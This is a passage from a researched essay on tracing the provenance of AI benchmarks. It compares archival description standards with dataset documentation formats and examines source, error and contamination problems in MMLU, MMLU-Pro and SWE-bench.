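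Their proposed remedy has three parts. The creators publish a report that covers the reasons for withdrawal, the plan for carrying it out, appeals, the timetable, later access to the data, and checks by conferences on new papers. A DOI still leads to that report after the data is gone. A central register lists every withdrawn dataset. The creators may also keep a closed copy for approved auditors, which is important for benchmarks because nobody can investigate an old score without a copy.

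Adoption has been partial. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now tells authors in its code of ethics not to use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them, and refers them to a list of withdrawn datasets. But in 2024 Longjohn and colleagues still found no standard process for withdrawal. They cited the Papers with Code page for Tiny Images, a withdrawn image collection, as a good example because it prominently warned researchers not to use the dataset. The page went offline when Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025.

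## What documentation formats ask for and what gets filled in

The warning about Tiny Images disappeared with the website that carried it. Facts about a benchmark's creator, sources, selection and custody are easy to lose in the same way if scattered across a paper, a web page and a forum post. Archivists gather such facts into one description of the fonds, and many follow an international standard. AI researchers have their own formats, which cover some of the same facts.

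### The archival standard and four AI formats

The International Council on Archives published the General International Standard Archival Description, or ISAD(G), in 1994 and revised it in 2000. The standard has 26 elements. An archivist describing the ministry's fonds would start with its title, dates and size, then describe the ministry's history, how the papers reached the archive, and what they contain. Other elements cover what archivists destroyed, how they arranged the files, who may read or copy them, and where to find copies and related papers.

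Archivists can use the same elements at several levels. They describe the whole fonds first, then a series such as "bridges", then a file, and occasionally a single letter. They state each fact at the highest level where it applies and don't repeat it lower down. The compiler of a medical benchmark could likewise name the funder once for the whole benchmark and the examination board once for each group of papers. Each question would then need little more than its number.

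The standard treats only six of its elements as essential for exchanging descriptions between countries: reference code, title, creator, dates, extent and level of description. An archivist can leave out custody and appraisal and still comply. Comparing the standard with AI formats therefore shows what each allows for recording, and real archival catalogues may contain much less.

*Datasheets*, which Gebru and her colleagues proposed in 2018, are the best known of the AI formats. They are questionnaires modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer dozens of questions in prose, from why they made the dataset to who will maintain it. In the same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed *data statements* for collections of language. These focus on who spoke or wrote the text, in which variety of the language, and who annotated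 it. If a collection reuses an older one, its creators should attach the older one's statement.

*BenchmarkCards*, by Anna Sokol and colleagues, is a short template for documenting benchmarks, with fields for purpose, audience, data source, scoring method, risks and licence. *Croissant*, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format that lists a dataset's files, their hashes and the fields inside them, so that a program can load the data without special instructions.

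The table compares the core versions of the four formats with eight elements of ISAD(G). An extension to Croissant adds fields on data collection and annotation.

| ISAD(G) element | Datasheets | Data statements | BenchmarkCards | Croissant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator history | Creator, client and funder, but no history | Speakers and annotators only | No | Creator's name |
| Custodial history | Current host only | Statements for reused datasets | No | No |
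| Source of acquisition | Yes | For reused datasets | Yes | Optional link |
| Appraisal and destruction | Sampling, cleaning, and whether raw data survives | Reasons for choosing texts | No | No |
| Arrangement | Splits and links between items | No | Data format only | Current files, fields and splits |
| Access | Yes | No | Licence | Licence and web address |
| Copies | Whether old versions stay available | No | No | Other addresses of the same dataset |
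| Related material | Papers that use the dataset | Reused datasets | Similar benchmarks | Optional links |

Custodial history is the clearest gap. None of the four formats has a place to record each successive holder of the data and the date they received it. A data statement's attachments come closest, but they describe earlier datasets, not the people who looked after them.

The formats also have no full counterpart to the element on appraisal and destruction. A compiler could answer every datasheet question about sampling and cleaning without producing the selection record described earlier, with its counts and reasons for rejection. The formats omit original order too. A Croissant file can describe the present arrangement of 335 medical questions in detail, but it has no standard field for their positions in the original exam papers, so the compiler would have to add a column to the data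 itself.

Datasheets partly cover the element on creator history, since they include questions about who paid for a dataset and on whose behalf its creators made it. If Epoch AI had completed one for FrontierMath, it would have had to answer "OpenAI" to both or leave conspicuous blanks. But the form has no direct question about whether the funder already holds the test questions and solutions, which was the fact that most affected how people read o3's score.

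### How well dataset creators fill in the forms

Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, examined the documentation of 25 datasets drawn at random from the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track between 2021 and 2023. Their rubric had 19 elements, based partly on archival studies and partly on data curation, the management of research data for later use. Three raters assessed each dataset, deciding for each element whether the documentation met a minimum standard, and then whether it met a standard of excellence fully, partially or not at all.

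Six of the 25 datasets had no datasheet or similar document. The other 19 had one, but some creators had altered the standard template and lost important questions. Others gave answers that were ambiguous or that the raters couldn't verify.

The raters often disagreed, and one of the four reasons Bhardwaj and colleagues identified is that some words mean different things in the two fields. In archival work, a reliable record is one "capable of standing for the facts to which it attests", in Duranti's phrase, whereas a computer scientist may call a system reliable because it keeps working. One rater gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a DOI and a maintenance plan, and another gave it none. The second rater was right by the archival definition, because a permanent link doesn't make the data accurate.

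Other criteria were too open-ended. Three raters gave different scores to the same discussion of one dataset's possible harms. The paper's text lists the scores as full, partial and none, but its table lists them as none, partial and none.

Raters also differed in how thoroughly they checked. One dataset was a CSV file, a plain table that almost any program can open. Two raters failed it on whether other systems could use it, and the third gave it the top score. Bhardwaj and colleagues thought it should meet the minimum standard, but noted that a CSV file is usable only if every column is defined.

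The last difficulty was deciding how much a dataset's creators should have to document, and in particular whether they must vouch for the integrity of other people's data that they build on. Drawing on the chain of custody, Bhardwaj and colleagues answered that creators should document everything they did themselves and point to other people's documentation for the rest. That seems a sensible division of work for benchmarks, provided the other documentation exists.

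Disagreements fell from 32% of ratings in the training round to 7% in the last round, after the team had clarified the rubric. By then the raters had also practiced, and they could read one another's ratings and revise their own, so the 7% figure doesn't show that a newcomer could apply the rubric consistently.

A follow-up, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), extended the sample to 60 datasets and cut the rubric to 18 elements. In the final round of 30 datasets, the best-documented one met 86% of the minimum standards and the worst met 39%. No dataset met more than half of the standards of excellence in full.

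These percentages don't measure how well the creators recorded origins, because they include two elements that an auditor could do without when tracing where a benchmark came from. One is environmental footprint, and the other is "context awareness", which required a statement about how the creators' own backgrounds might have shaped the data. None of the 30 datasets passed on either. The highest practical score was therefore 89%, so the best dataset did very well on the other 16 elements.

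Every dataset met the minimum standard for reliability, usually by describing what the data represented. Many fell short of excellence because readers had no way to check the description. One dataset's creators described the videos they had taken screen captures from but gave nobody else access to the videos. Readers have the same problem when a benchmark compiler writes "questions from national licensing examinations" without identifying the exam papers.

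Documentation didn't improve as NeurIPS tightened its rules. The median share of minimum standards met was 78% for datasets from 2021, 67% for 2022 and 61% for 2023. The share with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%, but with only ten datasets for each year, that means about eight became five, which could easily be chance. The figures are better evidence against a large improvement than for a decline.

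However, asking for documentation does seem to have some effect. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 NeurIPS papers that presented datasets with papers in journals devoted to scientific data. About 65% of the NeurIPS papers discussed the limits on generalising from the data, compared with 8% of the journal papers. Among papers on language datasets, 72% of those at NeurIPS described the circumstances of the speech or writing, compared with 17% of those in the journals. NeurIPS encouraged authors to attach documentation on such matters, but the two groups also wrote for different readers, which may explain part of the difference.

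By 2025 NeurIPS went further and required machine-readable metadata. *Croissant Baker* (2026) checked all 497 papers accepted to that year's track and found a retrievable Croissant file for 426 of them, or 86%. Of the 425 papers that gave a public address for their dataset, 423 had a file. Only three of the other 72 did. Large hosts such as Hugging Face generate these files automatically, so the high rate mainly shows that researchers had uploaded their data to a suitable host. It doesn't show how many filled in the optional fields. The rate was lower in the evaluation category, which is the closest to benchmarks, where 27 of 36 papers had a file.

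*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) objects that the conference's rules "still primarily emphasize descriptive metadata", and proposes measuring data quality as well. This is a fair objection to treating a completed form as a sign of quality, since a compiler can describe a poor benchmark accurately and completely. An accurate description is still useful to readers.

### Sixteen resources and their missing users

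*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) covers better-known resources: 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, DROP and the medical benchmark MedQA, and five collections of captioned images. Two raters read the public papers, dataset pages and code repositories. On each subject, they scored a resource 0 if the documentation omitted the subject, 1 if it mentioned the subject, and 2 if readers could inspect the subject through data fields, scoring rules or something similar. The raters agreed on all but one of the 96 scores.

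| Subject | Resources that mention it | Resources that make it inspectable |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced the content | 16 | 16 |
| Whom the results are meant to inform | 16 | 0 |
| Annotators | 9 | 0 |
| Spelling, date and unit conventions | 4 | 1 |
| How the scorer treats equivalent answers | 12 | 11 |
| Web addresses or other source metadata | 6 | 5 |

In the first row, benchmarks get credit for documenting a general source, such as examinations or Wikipedia, so MMLU gets full marks even though it doesn't identify where each question came from. The last row is closer to what an archivist would want, but the five benchmarks that met it are all image collections. None of the 11 text benchmarks had web addresses or similar metadata that the raters could inspect.

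Nine of the 16 resources mentioned their annotators, but none provided data about them that an outsider could audit. A reader might learn that qualified people had checked the answers, but not which answers a given person had checked or whether that person's answers differed from everyone else's.

The zero for intended users partly reflects a demanding test. Every resource included some statement about who might use the results or what they measured, and it's hard to say what would make such a statement inspectable. One possibility is to label each medical question with a country and a specialty. A children's hospital in Kenya could then count the questions that resemble its own work, and if there were only six, the overall score wouldn't be much use to it.

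Nayeem and Rafiei also tested how correct answers score when they follow a different convention. They took reference answers from DROP and changed the spelling ("color" to "colour") or the date order ("April 21, 2025" to "21 April 2025"), then scored both versions with DROP's official software. The score fell from 100% to 33.3% under exact match, which requires the answer to match the reference after the software cleans up both. It fell from 100% to 77.2% on a second measure, which gives partial credit for shared words. Reordered dates kept full credit on that measure because they contain the same words, while changed spellings lost 45.7 points on average.

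The test used only 12 pairs of answers from 11 questions, and eight of the 12 altered answers failed. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in score runs from 36.4 to 92.3 points. The starting score was guaranteed to be 100% because the researchers kept only pairs whose original answer earned full credit. DROP has thousands of questions, and most of their answers may have no such variant, so a British-sounding system might lose very little on the whole benchmark. The test still shows that the official scorer can reject a correct answer because of its spelling.

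DROP had received full marks for documenting how its scorer treats equivalent answers. Outsiders could find the fault in the scoring rule because it was published, but the benchmark could earn full marks without fixing it.

### Whether inspecting the tasks is enough

A sceptic might conclude that researchers should spend less time on forms and more on the tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for that view. It describes a system in which one AI agent gathers a benchmark's files and another checks each task for three kinds of fault: instructions that omit something necessary, software environments that lack a tool or file, and evaluations with a wrong answer or an unfair test. The second agent grades each fault as minor or major and cites the file where it found the evidence.

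The researchers used the system, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were most common in benchmarks on safety (42.2%) and medicine (41.5%) and least common in mathematics (13.2%). One task requires examining a project's history with a program that isn't installed. Another task's test rejects a correct program because its output lacks a final line break.

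Some of these reports will be wrong. To check the system, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had proposed independently. The repairs covered 21 separate faults, and the system had found 14 of them by a strict standard. Of its 24 findings, 14 matched a repair, but that understates its accuracy because the maintainers hadn't found every fault. Human reviewers judged eight of 11 findings on other tasks to be correct.

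That check used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave the auditing agent recordings of earlier attempts at the tasks, whereas the agent in the large survey saw only the tasks. The 25.7% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate that includes some false alarms and misses some faults. But it is too high to dismiss, and no study of documentation has found as many defects.

Wang and colleagues also report that removing the tasks flagged as faulty changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise alone is weak evidence that those tasks were faulty, because removing hard tasks that an auditor had mistaken for faulty ones would also raise the averages.

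The objection is strong for faults that an auditor can see in the finished tasks. It is much weaker for these others:

| Fault | Can an auditor find it by inspecting the tasks? | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing instruction or tool | Usually | Author's name, to ask what was intended |
| Wrong reference answer | Often, with enough expertise | Source of the answer |
| Scorer that rejects correct answers | Yes, by trying variants | Scoring rule and version |
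| Narrow range of sources | Partly | Source of each item |
| Questions that share an origin | Sometimes, from the wording | Source identifiers |
| Filter that concentrated errors | Finds the errors, but not the cause | Rejected items |
| Developer with early access | No | Ownership and access records |
| Use of the questions in training | No | Developer's training records |
| Altered copy | Only by comparison with another copy | Published hash |

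A narrow range of sources can be partly detected without provenance records. Nayeem and Rafiei searched the 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American conventions made up 62.4% of the matches in MedQA, the lowest share, and 94.4% in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the highest. But the result doesn't identify the writers, since an Indian examiner may write "color" and an American one may use kilograms. It also rests only on the items that contain a recognisable convention, which were fewer than 8% of those in TruthfulQA.

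As with FrontierMath, an auditor can't tell from the questions who has already seen them. Better auditing agents won't change this, because the task doesn't contain the evidence.

Records of origin also make inspection more useful. Suppose an agent flags 100 answers in the medical benchmark and 60 of them are wrong. A doctor still has to check all 100. If each question has a source identifier, she can start with the examination board's corrected key and may settle many in minutes. Wang and colleagues point out that expert authors tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, so a reviewer may also need to ask the author what a task was supposed to require.

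Inspection can catch false documentation, such as the claim about sources in the first version of JudgeSense. A compiler who has time only to inspect the tasks or to document them should probably inspect them, because wrong answers affect every score. But a benchmark that companies will use to compare their models needs both inspection and documentation, since the companies may differ in what they knew beforehand.

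None of these studies tests whether well-documented benchmarks contain fewer faults. Somebody could test this by scoring the documentation of the 168 benchmarks and comparing the scores with the faults found in each. Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about an hour per dataset in their later rounds, so one reader could finish the scoring in about a month. A strong relationship would suggest that careful documentation goes with careful construction, though it wouldn't show that filling in the form had prevented any mistakes.

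### What archives could borrow in return

Frances Corry, an information scholar at the University of Pittsburgh who helped develop the framework for withdrawing datasets, argued in *Can AI Provenance Inform Archival Provenance?* (2026) that archives should also learn from AI research. According to *New Open-Access Article* (Pejathaya, 2026), Corry traces how archival ideas shaped the documentation of AI datasets, including datasheets. She then asks whether the openness that researchers have developed for training data could help archives tell users the story behind a collection as well as what it contains.

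Datasheets come only partly from archival practice, since Gebru and her colleagues modeled them on the datasheets used in electronics. But Corry's proposal doesn't depend on an archival origin. A datasheet has direct questions about who collected the data, how much they were paid, what errors are known and which uses to avoid. ISAD(G) has no separate element for any of these. An archivist may mention them in a general note, but can easily leave them out.

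These questions would be useful for a digitised collection. If an archive scanned the ministry's bridge files and paid a contractor to transcribe them, a historian who searched the transcripts for "toll" and found nothing would want to know whether software or people had done the work, and how often they misread the handwriting. The ministry's history and the original order of the files wouldn't help with that.

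*Datasheets for Digital Cultural Heritage Datasets* (Alkemade, Claeyssens and colleagues, 2023) has already adapted the datasheet format for digital collections from libraries, archives and museums. This version may be easier to apply than Corry's broader proposal, because a digitised collection is already a dataset and its curators can ask the people who made it. Curators of a fonds acquired in 1890 would have to answer many of the questions with "unknown".

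## Tracing scraped material

Benchmark compilers often have to answer "unknown" when asked about the origins of questions they copied from the web only a year ago. Scraping means copying web pages in bulk, usually with software but sometimes by hand. Much of what an auditor would want to know was on the page, or one click away, when the compiler copied it.

### From web page to benchmark item

Suppose a revision website has a page headed "Prescribing, June 2019", with 20 questions from a medical licensing exam. An instruction at the top tells candidates to choose the drug they would try first. Below the questions, a reader has commented that the answer to question 9 is out of date. A compiler who wants these questions goes through about five steps, and each one can remove evidence of their origin:

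| Step | What the compiler does | What disappears if she records nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Searches for "medical licensing questions" and picks this site | The search terms, and the sites she overlooked or passed over |
| Copying | Pastes the text into a spreadsheet | The web address, the date, and the comment about question 9 |
| Filtering | Drops two questions that include X-rays | The fact that the exam covered radiology |
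| Cutting | Puts each question in its own row | The shared instruction, and which questions appeared together |
| Relabelling | Cuts five options to four, shuffles them, and renames the question "pharmacology 412" | The name of the exam, and the letter of the original answer |

These losses are avoidable. If she saved the whole page with its address and date before doing anything else, most of the evidence in the last column would survive.

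Some compilers deliberately remove evidence of where questions came from, to make it harder for models to recognise them from their training data. *CPsyExam* (2024), a Chinese psychology benchmark, stripped out question numbers and option letters and shuffled the options. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) treated English-language exam material similarly, removing page numbers and formatting that might identify a particular book. These precautions are reasonable, but an auditor would use a page number to look up the original answer.

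Compilers can publish an altered question and keep the original, with its source, in a closed file. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that browse the web, comes close to this. The writer of each candidate question had to submit the relevant web addresses, the exact location of the evidence and the date of access. The team then released the benchmark in encoded form, with a key for people who want to read it. These writers had the sources in front of them because they were writing questions for the benchmark, but anyone copying a question from a website can also see its source and could record it.

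### What web archivists record about a crawl

Libraries and archives have been saving websites since the 1990s. An archivist chooses a list of starting addresses, called *seeds*, and gives them to a *crawler*, a program that saves each page and follows its links. The archivist also sets rules about which links to follow and when to stop. Many crawlers save pages in a standard format called WARC, which stores each server's response with the page's address and the time of capture.

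In a 2018 study, Emily Maemura and colleagues compared how curators had created and documented three web collections. Software had recorded some of the choices and events automatically, but there was little documentation of how they affected one another. Suppose an archivist tells a crawler to skip a newspaper's calendar, the newspaper blocks crawlers from its sports pages, and the crawl then reaches its storage limit. A later reader finds no articles from May and can't tell which of these caused the gap. To find out, she would need the crawl's seeds, dates, exclusions, limits and software settings, and preferably a note on why the archivist wanted the newspaper.

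Ed Summers and Ricardo Punzalan interviewed archivists and technologists who select web material and reported in 2017 that people and software share the work of appraisal. Some of the judgement about what to keep is built into the crawler's rules. A benchmark compiler who accepts a default setting may therefore exclude material without noticing. For example, a crawler that stops three links from a website's front page will miss older exam papers kept four links away.

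Some gaps in scraped material don't need to be filled. Kieran Hegarty, who studied national web archives, argued in 2022 that a gap can reflect "people expressing agency over the contexts in which they interact". Doctors who discuss difficult cases on a forum may require a password because they don't want outsiders to copy the discussion. The compiler should leave the forum out and record that it was closed. Otherwise, it will look the same in the finished benchmark as a source that timed out or was never searched, and only those two are reasons to try again.

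### Whether the crawler's operator is the creator

A national library that crawls the revision website creates the seed list, the crawl rules, the log and the saved copies. The page itself is harder to count as the library's record than the town's letter was to count as the ministry's, because the town wrote to the ministry to get a bridge and the website's owner didn't write the page for the library.

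The saved copy of a page is evidence that a particular server sent that text to a crawler at a particular time, which the crawler's operator can vouch for. The page itself is evidence of what an examiner or website owner did, and the operator knows no more about that than any other visitor to the site.

Compilers should list Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes enormous crawls of the web, under custody. It would pass most of Duchein's tests for a creator, but it only made the copy. The page's author needs a separate entry, even if the entry is "unknown".

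### MMLU's unnamed sources

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for American graduate-school and medical licensing exams and questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Hand collection can leave a poorer record than a crawl, because a crawler keeps a log.

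The MMLU paper names several sources as examples but doesn't connect them to individual questions. In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues promised a list of question sources so that developers could keep those pages out of training data. Such a list seems to exist. A user in a forum thread titled *Is data leakage of MMLU possible?* mentions a file of "contaminated links" for developers to exclude, and reports that it omitted a page where a sample question appeared. But a list of pages to avoid doesn't show which question came from which page, and there is no sign that the team ever published a source for each question.

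The number of questions in MMLU's test set varies between versions. The original paper reports 14,079, the copy that later researchers checked for errors had 14,042, and the team that built MMLU-Pro started from 13,937. Duplicates may explain part of the second drop. The differences are about 1%, too small to affect most comparisons, but a numbered release with a list of changes would have explained them.

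### Errors in MMLU and where they arose

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) provides the best evidence on MMLU's quality. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject, producing a corrected subset called MMLU-Redux. They looked for an exact copy of each question online. If they found one, they compared its answer with MMLU's and then made their own judgement. From these 5,700 questions, the team estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

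Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the sampled questions, but with only 166 questions in total it would have about 95 errors. Professional law had a rate of 18%, but with 1,534 questions it would have about 276 errors, nearly a third of the estimated total. Someone with time to repair only one subject should probably start with law.

Because the experts traced many questions to likely sources, they could often see where an error had come from:

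| Example | What went wrong | Step |
|---|---|---|
| An argument concludes that Timothy is inedible, and no question follows | The source told readers to name the fallacy, but MMLU omits the instruction | Cutting |
| An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" | The equation is missing | Cutting |
| Part of a chemistry question appears as option A, and the real option D is gone | Software or a person misread a question that ran over several lines | Cutting |
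| None of the four options in a chemistry question is right | The correct answer was the fifth option in the source | Relabelling |
| Two electrical engineering answers are wrong | They differ from the answers on the source website | Copying |
| A logic question accepts one formula and rejects an equivalent one | The error was already in the source | None |

Going back to the source would fix the electrical engineering answers, but a logician would have to correct the logic question in the last row. For some chemistry questions, MMLU's answer differed from the source's, and the experts could not identify why. In virology, Gema and colleagues suspected that someone had misread a single textbook's website. If so, copying the material from that website correctly could quickly fix much of the virology set.

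Knowing the sources also helped the experts notice duplication. Questions from one textbook on sports biochemistry appear under both the college medicine and clinical knowledge subjects. An analyst who treated the two as independent samples would underestimate the uncertainty, as with the exam papers discussed earlier.

Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes the ranking of models, but their two main examples are weaker evidence than they appear. In virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model rose from 16th place to first, but only 43 questions were left, and it tied with three other models, all one question ahead of the next group. In human sexuality, GPT-4 supposedly fell from 91% to 43% when the team removed 17 of 100 questions. Removing questions can't explain that drop, because a model that gets 91 of 100 questions right must get at least 74 of any 83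 of them right, or 89%. Something else must have changed between the two measurements.

The corrections in MMLU-Redux contain at least one mistake. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes an independent review of 100 of the same high-school mathematics questions. The two reviews agreed on 99. On the remaining question, an MMLU-Redux expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. MMLU-Redux keeps the original answer beside each suggested correction, so anyone can reverse the change.

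### How the questions passed into later benchmarks

By 2024 most leading models scored 86% or 87% on MMLU, which made them hard to tell apart. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) responded with *MMLU-Pro*, a harder benchmark of 12,032 questions. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then merged the 57 subjects into 14, added questions from a website and two other benchmarks, and used GPT-4-Turbo to increase the options from four to ten. Experts reviewed the results.

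In the MMLU questions, the reviewers found 350 wrong answers and 385 questions that were unclear, incomplete or unsuitable for multiple choice, together about 9% of the 8,051 questions left after filtering. MMLU-Redux's figures for roughly the same kinds of fault add up to about 5% of the unfiltered benchmark. A filter that removed 42% of the questions but kept every faulty one would raise that share to 8.6%. A difficulty filter should raise the share of faulty questions, but the close match is partly luck because the two teams defined faults differently.

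The extra options in MMLU-Pro introduced new errors. Among the questions taken from MMLU, reviewers found and removed 1,953 cases in which an option marked wrong was right, mostly because GPT-4-Turbo had written a correct answer where a wrong one was intended. Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's original errors still remain in MMLU-Pro.

MMLU-Pro labels each question with its immediate source, such as an MMLU subject, but the labels don't show where MMLU got its questions. All of the law, health, history and philosophy questions come from MMLU, so readers can trace them back only one step. Anyone who builds on MMLU-Pro will inherit this gap, however carefully they document their own work.

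Image benchmarks have the same problem. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a recheck of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used for more than a decade. Labelling errors were 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in benchmarks derived from ImageNet as in the original. The paper acknowledges that new labels do not make the origins of the photographs any more certain.

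Building a benchmark from new web material doesn't necessarily make its questions easier to trace. *MMLU-CF* (2024) extracted 2.7 million questions from more than 200 billion web documents, then filtered and reworded them to make memorised answers less useful. The finished questions came from over 1,000 web domains, which is good evidence of variety but doesn't identify the source of any particular question.

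Naming the sources can be easy. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (2024) lists the five websites that supplied its exam questions, including the Highway Bureau's bank of driving-theory questions. It notes that the paper on an earlier Taiwanese benchmark, TMMLU-plus, did not disclose where its questions came from.

### SWE-bench and its complete trail

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can repair real software. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released it in October 2023, after scraping its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults there by opening *issues*. Programmers submit repairs as *pull requests*, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. Each saved state of the code is a *commit*, identified by a hash calculated from its contents.

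The team reduced the pull requests to a benchmark in two stages:

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Pull requests from 12 popular Python projects | 93,139 |
| Accepted, linked to an issue, and with changes to the project's tests | 11,407 |
| Code runs, and at least one test fails before the repair and passes after it | 2,294 |

A system receives the text of the issue and the code from before the repair. It solves the task if its repair passes the tests. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

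Each SWE-bench task includes the project's name, the commit, the issue text, the accepted fix, the tests and the date. Its identifier contains the pull request number, so an auditor can open the original page and read the programmers' discussion. The project names also make one weakness easy to see, which is that Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplied 850 of the 2,294 tasks, or 37%. An auditor could not calculate what share of MMLU's questions came from each textbook.

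SWE-bench's trail survived largely because its material came from GitHub. Much like a Prussian registry office, GitHub numbers issues and pull requests as they come in, dates them and links related ones. The SWE-bench team only had to keep these records, whereas the students who collected MMLU's questions would have had to write down most of this information themselves. Both benchmarks consist of material copied from the web, so scraping can't explain the loss of MMLU's provenance.

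Good records didn't make the SWE-bench tasks fair. In August 2024, OpenAI published a review in which 93 software developers checked 1,699 of them, three to a task. They flagged 38.3% because the issue was too vague and 61.1% because the tests might reject a valid repair. OpenAI counted the most severe of the three opinions, which pushes these rates up. After discarding 68.3% of the tasks, it released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its GPT-4o model was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

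The original purpose of the documents explains many of these faults. A user who reports a bug writes to people who know the code and can ask for more detail. The programmer who fixes it writes tests to check that fix, and has no reason to allow for every other fix that might work. The issue and the tests are excellent evidence of how the project dealt with the bug, but they were not written to assess someone else's ability to fix it.

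Even the reviewed set, SWE-bench Verified, had many faulty tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported flawed tests in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its models often failed. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that the issue never mentioned. In another, the original pull request fixed three separate faults, but the task described only one. An auditor can confirm this kind of mismatch by tracing the task back to its pull request.

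OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because models failed them, so the rate across all 500 is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, which is already 16% of the benchmark. If passing those 82 requires guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original repair, a system that does neither could score at most about 84%. The leading models had reached about 81%.

OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, because any developer's crawler can access the same pages that an auditor consults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

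Benchmarks with quite different histories have also lost much of their value for comparing leading models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks they studied were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to separate reliably. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

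### What nobody can recover afterwards

A benchmark compiler who kept good records can usually answer an auditor's questions about her own work, but she can do less about facts that were already missing when she collected the material or that later disappeared from the web.

The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of the web pages it sampled from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. Even with a page's address and date, an auditor may find no copy in a web archive. The code in SWE-bench is less likely to be lost because many people hold full copies of each project's code. The commit identifier shows whether a copy is exact. The original discussion around the code is easier to lose because users can edit what they wrote.

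An auditor can rarely identify a document's author from its web address. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried an easier task, using addresses to link 30.9 billion web documents to countries and territories. They succeeded for 25.61% of the documents, and warned that a country or territory label doesn't show where the author lives.

Some MMLU questions mention the "solid slope" fallacy, a term that Gema and colleagues could trace only to a set of flashcards on Quizlet, a study website. Perhaps a teacher invented the term, or a student misheard "slippery slope". Without asking the author, nobody can find out what the questions were supposed to mean.

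Reposting makes it hard to tell which text was copied from which. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 MMLU questions. For 25.3% of them, the results contained the correct answer. A page containing the answer might be the source, a copy of the source, or a copy of MMLU. This is why MMLU-Redux labels its findings as potential sources.

*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English language models, may have the direction of copying backwards. It describes an educational website that "leaked" a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions. Gema and colleagues had traced all the questions in that subject to a website called Electrical4U. If the two sites are the same, the students who compiled MMLU copied the questions from the website. A copy of the page dated before MMLU's release, if one exists, would show which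 came first.

Consent is the hardest thing to supply later. Compilers often record a licence instead, or a rule about which sites to use. For its benchmark of college-level questions with images, *MMMU* (2023) required collectors to avoid any site that prohibited copying or redistribution. This rule respects the site's owner, who may not have written the questions. In answer to a standard question about consent, Gema and colleagues cited MMLU's MIT licence and said their own annotators had agreed. The licence records what MMLU's compilers allow others to do, but it can't show that the people who wrote the questions consented to their use.

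Permission to copy a text does not mean that its writer agreed to a particular use. Someone who reported a Django bug in 2015 knew that the report was public, but had little reason to expect it to become a test for AI systems. A benchmark's compiler could ask the users whose accounts are still active whether they agree, and record "not asked" for everyone else.

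## Tracing crowdsourced material

Consent is easier to get when a compiler pays people to write or check her questions, because she can ask them before they start. She can also keep records as they work. She often crowdsources this work, which means dividing it among many people through a website that recruits and pays them. Together, the compiler and the website hold nearly everything an auditor would want to know, but little of it reaches the people who use the benchmark.

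### From instructions to a published answer

Suppose the compiler of the medical benchmark wants to check her answer key. She writes instructions, recruits doctors through a crowdsourcing platform, and has five of them answer each of the 335 questions. She drops doctors who fail too many test questions, takes the most popular answer to each question, and publishes the result. Every stage creates records, but they don't survive equally well:

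| Stage | Records it creates | What readers usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text, worked examples, later corrections | Sometimes the final text |
| Recruitment | Eligibility rules, pay, who applied and who dropped out | The rules, and sometimes the pay |
| Platform | Account numbers, times, payments, rejected work | The platform's name |
| Individual answers | Each doctor's choice on each question | Seldom anything |
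| Quality checks | Test questions, failures, dismissed doctors | A sentence or two |
| Aggregation | The rule for combining answers and breaking ties | The rule |
| Release | The final answers | The final answers |

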